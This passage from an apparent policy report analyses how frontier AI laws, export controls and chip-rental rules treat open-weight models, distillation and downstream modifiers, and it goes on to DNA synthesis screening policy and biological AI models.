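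Defenders of the exemption argue that controlling open models would do more harm than good. According to a Just Security essay on software export bans, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful. The controls would also do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security essay argues that universities, start-ups and most governments will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own, so if American developers stopped publishing theirs, these users would turn to Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that open models also help to spread defensive tools, and recommends that policymakers drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

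These are good reasons not to control a file that anyone can already download, but less convincing reasons to let a developer publish any model at all. Chinese alternatives matter only if they are about as capable as the model in question, which depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

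Current law gives officials little say over the decision to publish. SB 53 doesn't require the company to get the state's approval for a release. In the EU, the company would have to assess and reduce systemic risks first, and the AI Office can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Such an order wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the period before publication, when one company holds the weights and a government knows whom to regulate. Another is the supply of advanced chips, which anyone still needs after publication to run a large model for many users or train a better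 one from it. Controls on chips are well established, but controls on publication raise a constitutional problem in the United States.

### Whether weights are speech

Lawyers call a requirement to get permission before publishing a "prior restraint", and American courts are especially suspicious of it. In the 1990s, the government used export law to require a license for posting encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges found the requirement unconstitutional for source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

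Nobody reads model weights the way programmers read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, so the cases treating encryption code as speech don't carry over. An opposing essay in Lawfare contends that language models are models of human expression and may count as "pure speech". On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that safety laws can stand because a chatbot's answers are often not a message from any person, but that some laws about weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional.

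How a law restricts model weights may matter as much as how weights are classified. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify a restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint. A licensing office with broad discretion could refuse one developer because of its politics and approve another with a similar model, or it could delay a release for months without refusing it.

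Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. In the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court held that censors had to decide quickly, that they had to go to court themselves to stop a film, and that the court had to rule promptly. By contrast, Congress has exempted most export licensing from ordinary judicial review. A rule adding published weights to the export control list would be simple to draft, but it would put them into a system with few of these protections.

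4E091 largely avoided the problem by exempting published weights. Selling closed weights to one buyer looks more like trade than public speech, so a revived control on them would be easier to defend in court than a control on publication.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a competitor sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so distillation would not trigger the security duties in SB 53 or the licensing requirement in 4E091, even if the copy became almost as capable as the original. How SB 53 treats the competitor's model would depend on the competitor's own training compute and revenue, which may both be below the thresholds.

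Developers rely mainly on contracts to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of theirs. Their terms of service commonly forbid customers to do this, but suing a company in another country for breach of contract is slow, and a competitor can hide behind resellers or false names. Copyright is a weak alternative, since American law requires a human author. Trade secret law allows people to learn a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A developer could argue that using fake accounts makes the method unlawful, or that getting around a block on an account is unauthorized access to a computer. Both arguments depend on how the competitor gained access to the model, so neither makes distillation itself illegal.

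Just Security's article on model outputs argues that technical information about a controlled item, such as a missile guidance system, is subject to export control even if an AI model wrote it. The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that an expert judged likely to be controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct.

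The article concludes that the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model, and may be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. An answer to one person also doesn't count as published. The developer therefore has a demanding duty for each answer, but this duty largely doesn't cover distillation. A competitor can learn a great deal from a million worked solutions to ordinary programming problems, none of which contains controlled information.

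According to Tech Policy Press, members of the Trump administration suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and an industry campaign opposed these proposals. Such restrictions could keep American companies from using a distilled model, but its Chinese developer would still have it.

### Renting chips in another country

The November 2026 rule that abolished 4E091 also tightened the controls on chips. Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the most advanced American chips, but they could legally rent time on them in other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that the export regulations didn't cover remote computing services, a view it repeated in 2014. According to the bureau's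 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that starts serving such companies after receiving its chips needs a license at that point. Those already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The bureau decides case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau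 sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts shipments for companies with American headquarters or parents.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Almost any attempt to train a frontier model from scratch would therefore exceed the limit.

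The new rule's allowance is much too high to stop someone from using a finished model. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight H100s, which together use about 1 percent of the allowance. A Chinese company that had stolen or downloaded the weights could run and fine-tune the model on rented chips in another country without triggering the rule.

The rule also controls chips, not models, so querying a hosted model isn't an export under it. That is arguable, because the text refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a company that buys an enormous number of answers is indirectly using chips. Even on that reading, the license would concern chips in a foreign data center. Chips in American data centers appear to fall outside the rule, which applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company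 could therefore distill a model that runs in Virginia without anyone needing a license under this rule, though it might need licensed chips to train a large model on the answers.

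## Models changed by someone other than their developer

Companies that download an open model often change it before using it. A hospital might fine-tune one on medical notes, and a criminal might train one to stop refusing dangerous requests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who alters a model that someone else developed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

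Lawmakers wrote the frontier laws mainly with original developers in mind, but the laws still need a rule for when a change is large enough to make the modifier responsible. Both the EU and the American states base their rules on compute.

### The European one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

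Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the threshold is fixed at one third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ when it does not. The Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations.

If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and a start-up fine-tunes it with 10²², the start-up has used 0.02 percent of the original compute. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the start-up would have to do roughly 1,700 times as much training to reach it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, eight H100 chips would finish the fine-tuning in about five weeks but would need about 165 years to reach the threshold.

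| What the start-up knows about the original model | Line for becoming a provider | Start-up's 10²² operations as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| It took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.06% |
| It has systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| It has no systemic risk, and its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 30% |

Oddly, a company that modifies a model can be free of duties because it knows how much compute was used to train the original. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to alter the model in the example would be below the threshold if it knew the original compute, and above it otherwise.

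The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of text takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models. The drawback is that the threshold rises with the size of the original. Someone could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to alter the model in the example and stay under the threshold, even though the Act would presume systemic risk in a new model trained with that much compute.

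The Commission's draft of April 2025 would have covered that modifier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the draft set the line at a third of 10²⁵ operations for every model presumed to have systemic risk, and it counted the original model's compute together with the modifier's if the original was below 10²⁵. The final test for modifiers does not combine the two. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes the systemic-risk threshold. But the addition is only 22 percent of the original, so the second company would probably not be a provider.

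The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider, and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more compute in future. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

### Duties above and below the line

A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes, summarize the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. It doesn't have to document the rest of the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the additional systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both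 companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a change that falls below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. But a modifier has no duty to tell the original provider what it did, so the provider may be responsible for a change it doesn't know about.

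A company that licenses a closed model can solve part of this by contract. Orrick suggests requiring customers to report modifications, accept audits and pay any fines they cause. Contracts work less well for open models, because the Act's relief for open-source releases depends on letting people modify the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate license terms that restrict dangerous uses, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to follow them.

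It is also unclear whether a series of small changes counts cumulatively toward the one-third threshold. A company might fine-tune the same model every month for years without any single round coming near it. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the Commission counts the rounds together.

The gap is smaller when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model without receiving the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. If the original provider is considered to have made it, the modified version is still the provider's model, and its duties continue however little compute the change took. The provider can also inspect the training data and shut the modified version down.

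Other laws can apply to small modifiers because of what they do with a model. A company that builds a modified model into a hiring tool will come under the EU's high-risk rules when those rules take effect in December 2027. Williams and colleagues also mention the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which as introduced in 2025 included an offense covering AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. That offense depends on the purpose of the change, so it can cover even a quick modification.

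### Developers and modifiers in California and New York

According to the text in AGORA, California's SB 53 adds the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning or other "material modifications" to the compute used for the model's original training. The RAISE Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words. A developer therefore can't escape either law by stopping a training run just below 10²⁶ operations and calling the rest fine-tuning.

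Both laws treat a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If a start-up uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10²⁶, it is not a frontier developer, although the result is still a frontier model. The start-up therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a critical safety incident.

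Read literally, the definitions allow a frontier model to have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. A court could avoid this by counting the original compute as the second company's. But then any student who fine-tuned a large enough open model would also be a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the California legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies.

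The same problem could arise inside a corporate group. Both states add up the revenue of affiliated companies, but California's definitions do not require adding up their compute. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do itself. The EU's guidelines guard against this better because they treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

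The $500 million revenue threshold matters only for companies that have already met the compute test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under either law if it uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a frontier model. A start-up below the revenue threshold that used more than 10²⁶ operations to extend someone else's model would be a frontier developer but would not have to write a safety framework, just as if it had trained the model itself.

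New York's original text was broader in some respects. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it defined large developers by compute, and the 2026 amendment replaced that test with the revenue threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original also covered models derived from a frontier model through distillation. The amendment removed that provision, which could have applied to an imitation trained with far less compute than the model it copied.

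The original developer may still have a duty under SB 53. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A large developer that publishes its weights therefore arguably has to consider what others could turn the model into. It would set its own standard for this, as it does for the rest of its framework.

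### Ways around a compute threshold

Laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that weaken this connection, all of which have ordinary commercial uses. They checked the techniques against the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Later rules have closed some of the loopholes they found.

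| Technique | Estimated effect on the compute needed | EU rules | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the threshold | Moves some training to a later stage | Count the provider's own fine-tuning | Count the developer's own fine-tuning |
| Reusing an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less | Do not count the teacher's training | Do not mention the teacher's training |
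| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained weights | 20–76% less | Count training of the reused weights | Probably count it as a material modification |
| Using more compute for each answer | Usually about 100 times less training; 1,000 to 10,000 times less for math and coding | Do not count it | Do not count it |

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They derive the figure from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Error varies by about 1 percent between otherwise similar runs, so a 2 percent improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. In those data, a 2 percent improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent. The argument concerns general ability, but they acknowledge that one fine-tuning method greatly improved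 results on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

Reuse is harder to deal with because the new model benefits from training compute that isn't counted in its own total. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller student model that falls below it. The Commission's later guidelines count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

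This maneuver would help a developer less in California. Training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is above $500 million, its framework must cover risks from using the teacher internally. But the student would need no transparency report if its own training stayed below 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, the outcome may depend on whether the Commission regards the student as a stage in the teacher's development or as a separate model. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "model" broadly and mentions distillation as one reason it is difficult to say where a model begins and ends.

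Even if a company counts every operation, a model it expands from an older one can stay below the threshold, because it may need only half the usual compute to match a model above it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold to match the savings, for example to a tenth of its normal level for distilled models. Regulators would then have to establish how each developer trained its model, and the savings vary widely between experiments. The totals are also approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations might have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵.

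Using more compute on each answer adds to the cost of every question, so it is an expensive way for a company with millions of customers to avoid regulation. That cost matters less to a small group that needs only a few very good answers, and the group could apply the technique to an open model long after the developer had finished counting its training compute.

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or reach, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power.

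### How other fields treat altered products

Williams and colleagues compare AI with industries whose products also change after leaving the original maker. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, for example in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer that changes an approved drug can notify regulators if the change is minor, but needs approval first if the change could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

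Similarly, in aviation, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use, and anyone who alters the design needs a supplemental one. If a company develops fuel-saving winglets, it must test how they affect the whole aircraft, since a well-made part can still make an aircraft unsafe. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

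These systems classify a change by its likely effect. The one-third rule uses compute, which measures the effort behind a change. This is much like deciding whether winglets need a certificate by comparing their cost with the cost of building the aircraft, which aviation regulators don't do. The Commission's underlying test does concern effects, but the Commission has given modifiers no other specific indicator of when a change is significant.

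The comparison with drugs and aircraft has limits. Regulators approve the original drug or aircraft first, so they can measure changes against it, but none of the frontier AI laws requires approval before release. An altered aircraft also has an owner and a registration number, while anyone can alter a copy of a model in private.

For chemicals and food, suppliers bear much of the responsibility. EU law requires companies that sell certain ingredients for explosives to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Food businesses must record who supplied each product and which business they sold it to, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. Developers of hosted models could similarly check customers before letting them fine-tune. A developer that publishes its weights for download has no sale at which to make such checks, but it could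 still publish instructions and warnings, as makers of food additives must.

### The argument over a high line

The Commission set a high threshold mainly to protect companies that build on other people's models. A spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many EU businesses don't develop general-purpose models. If every fine-tuned version made its creator a provider, a five-person firm adapting a model for dentists would need a copyright policy, technical documentation and perhaps a systemic-risk assessment. Williams and colleagues expect such costs to drive some small companies out of the market and increase the power of the largest developers.

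A high threshold for shifting responsibility to modifiers also makes responsibility easier to trace. Regulators can find a few dozen original developers, but could not supervise tens of thousands of modifiers. Many modifiers know too little about the original model to assess it properly, and there may not be enough experts to help them all. Keeping the original developer responsible gives it a reason to consider in advance how people might change its model.

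The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to the danger of a change, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Compute can also be a poor guide to gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research on improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

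Lowering the line would not solve this. At 15 percent, the line in the earlier example would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, still 750 times what the start-up used. A line low enough to cover the start-up would also cover thousands of harmless projects.

The argument from traceability also has a weakness, because the original developer is easy to find, but finding it may not explain what went wrong if someone else altered the model. Keeping a brief record of which model a company started from and what it changed would take little effort, and food businesses of every size already keep similar records. The Commission requires comparable documentation only from modifiers above the threshold, whom regulators would find most easily anyway.

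Williams and colleagues propose a test that depends less on compute. Only people who modify a model that the law already regulates could have duties under it. They would have them if they knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or had other reason to believe that they had made it unacceptably dangerous. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had controlled it. The dental firm would normally have no duties, but someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals would, even if the work took an hour.

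This would match duties to danger better than the one-third rule, though modifiers would have to judge for themselves whether a risk was unacceptable. Williams and colleagues do not recommend it yet. They found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. They want governments to investigate incidents first. A criminal who strips a model's safeguards in private would not register anyway. Williams and colleagues therefore give priority to rules for original developers, who can test the effects of altering a model and add protections before release.

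## DNA synthesis screening and biological AI models

A person who alters an AI model in private may never deal with a regulator, but making a virus from a computer's design requires physical DNA or RNA. Screening orders for synthetic DNA therefore gives governments another chance to stop a dangerous design from being built. The White House issued new rules on such orders in November 2026, but they apply only to buyers who receive federal research funding. Neither those rules nor the frontier AI laws do much about the specialized models that design biological molecules.

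### How screening works

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides. A computer can store their order, or sequence, as text, and an AI model can write a new one. In synthesis, a machine builds the physical chain from that text. A living cell can copy and use the chain, but not a text file. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), a US government advisory board recommended in 2006 that policymakers concentrate on synthesis. That same year, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately.

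Screening starts with software that compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, the supplier also considers who the customer is, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 federal framework required the supplier to confirm that the customer raised no red flags, belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the material.

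Companies started screening DNA synthesis orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, wrote a common protocol, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a supplier that didn't screen. The 2024 framework tied screening to federal grants. It was to cover sequences of 200 nucleotides or more at first and 50 or more from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the replacement came 15 months late.

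### The November 2026 policy

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, of November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, summarizes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

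To qualify, a supplier must have covered orders of 50 or more nucleotides checked by a verified screener, which may be an outside company. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A 50-nucleotide threshold catches more than a 200-nucleotide one, but short sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance, so reviewers can expect more false alarms.

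Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and verify the screeners. It will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating malicious customers. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

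The policy treats a benchtop machine much like a supplier. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, and it can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions NIST has verified.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against it. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

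The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. That schedule depends on NIST, because no supplier can qualify without a verified screener. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts the funding is assured, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*.

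### Buyers and machines outside the policy

NSTM-6 is enforced through federal grants, so it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for enforcing this.

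A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may find it simplest to screen everyone, though it doesn't have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

Private buyers are still subject to the Federal Select Agent Program, which restricts who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, regardless of funding source. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the program covers only certain agents and that no broader federal biosecurity law has enforceable penalties.

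Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the policy applies only to new synthesizers, not to those laboratories already own, as 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. Gronvall also worries that scientists can alter an organism in many ways without synthesizing DNA from scratch, and a rule about synthesis orders doesn't cover those methods.

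Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, criticizes the policy for exempting orders below 50 nucleotides and for applying only to federally funded researchers. He still welcomes it because it makes misuse harder, and he hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so a later president can rewrite it without Congress. It also has limited influence abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

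### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require screening by anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and by makers and resellers of synthesis machines. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 3741, in January 2026. Its requirements would apply whether or not the buyer has grant funding, and would cover foreign suppliers with American customers.

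The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would have to update them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. The bill also provides for a system that would protect customers' privacy while helping suppliers detect a dangerous sequence split across several orders, which no supplier could recognize alone. To limit the burden, the bill would let suppliers offer universities a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organizations for up to $750,000.

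The bill would still leave some gaps. Its definition excludes an American supplier that sells only to foreign customers. It also excludes a laboratory that makes DNA for its own use on a machine it already owns, because the laboratory sells nothing.

The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both the House and Senate bills and wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers. Under that law, as in the Senate bill, Commerce would write the rules and NIST would test the screeners. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

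Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, which would also bind the competitors that undercut them. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* (2026) published by GEN, a biotechnology magazine. Large suppliers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench the large suppliers.

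The table compares the American measures with three foreign ones, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as of early 2026.

| Measure | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy NSTM-6 | Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Buyers can lose federal funding | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the US | Damages of up to $750,000 | Introduced January 2026 |
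| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits; penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Regulators would work out the details | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

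The EU's proposal would be the strictest for a large company. A supplier with $400 million in annual revenue could face a penalty of $20 million in Europe. The Senate bill caps damages at $750,000, although it doesn't specify whether the cap applies per violation.

China has no national screening policy, but major Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and argue that a US law covering the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That assumes foreign suppliers would apply the same checks to customers outside the United States.

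### Models trained on biology

A biological AI model learns from genomes or proteins instead of human language, and can predict what a mutation will do or propose a molecule with a chosen function. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion nucleotides of DNA from across all forms of life. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. They add that no published study has yet demonstrated a working new human pathogen designed by AI.

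Evo 2 falls far below the training compute thresholds in the frontier laws. Its largest version has 40 billion weights, so the usual estimate of training compute gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fiftieth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Small biological models can still perform well because they don't have to learn unrelated subjects such as law, history and programming.

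Lowering the thresholds would not be enough to cover such models, because the frontier laws also require a model to be general-purpose. In the EU, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it produces language and more than 10²³ operations were used in training it. Evo 2 exceeds that number but produces DNA sequences. The Commission can designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

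One American rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the one for other models, and Evo 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of about 20. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws that followed didn't copy the biological threshold.

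Company safety frameworks don't fill the gap either, because each covers only the models of the company that wrote it, and universities and nonprofit institutes develop many biological models. New York exempts academic research, so its universities would not be covered even if their models were larger.

The federal government's main policy on dangerous biology concerns laboratory work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that on July 28, 2026, the White House restricted what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research and certain international research. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy applies to a computer-generated design for a dangerous organism if researchers plan to create it. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless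 an "entity of concern", such as a listed country, is involved.

Developers have therefore decided for themselves what safeguards to use. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools, and 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers were not reserving the riskiest tools for vetted users.

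Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, the usual safeguard for chatbots, works poorly for genomic models because they are given a string of nucleotides to continue rather than a request in words that may reveal what the user wants. Evo 2's developers instead left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, which made misuse harder but did not prevent it. Other researchers later fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to predict which variants of the Covid-19 virus could evade immunity.

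### Between the model and the order

Suppose a privately funded company in Texas downloads an open biological model, fine-tunes it and uses it to design a virus for delivering gene therapy. Its scientists mean no harm, but the virus would be more dangerous than they realize. They order the DNA from a supplier that has no federally funded customers.

The model is too small and too specialized to fall under the frontier laws, so its developer has no duty under them to assess what it could design. The company isn't a frontier developer, and the supplier doesn't have to screen the order. The Select Agent Program would apply only if its list covered the virus, and it might not cover a new design. Everyone could therefore comply with the rules without anyone checking whether the virus was dangerous.

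If the company had a federal grant and NSTM-6 were fully in force, a verified screener would check the order, which would be an improvement. But screening has relied heavily on similarity to known threats, and NIST has warned that current tools could miss new sequences designed by AI. The model's developer may know more about what the model can produce, but the policy doesn't require the developer to tell NIST or the screeners. The Congressional Research Service points out that NSTM-6 gives duties to suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" to the developers of design tools.

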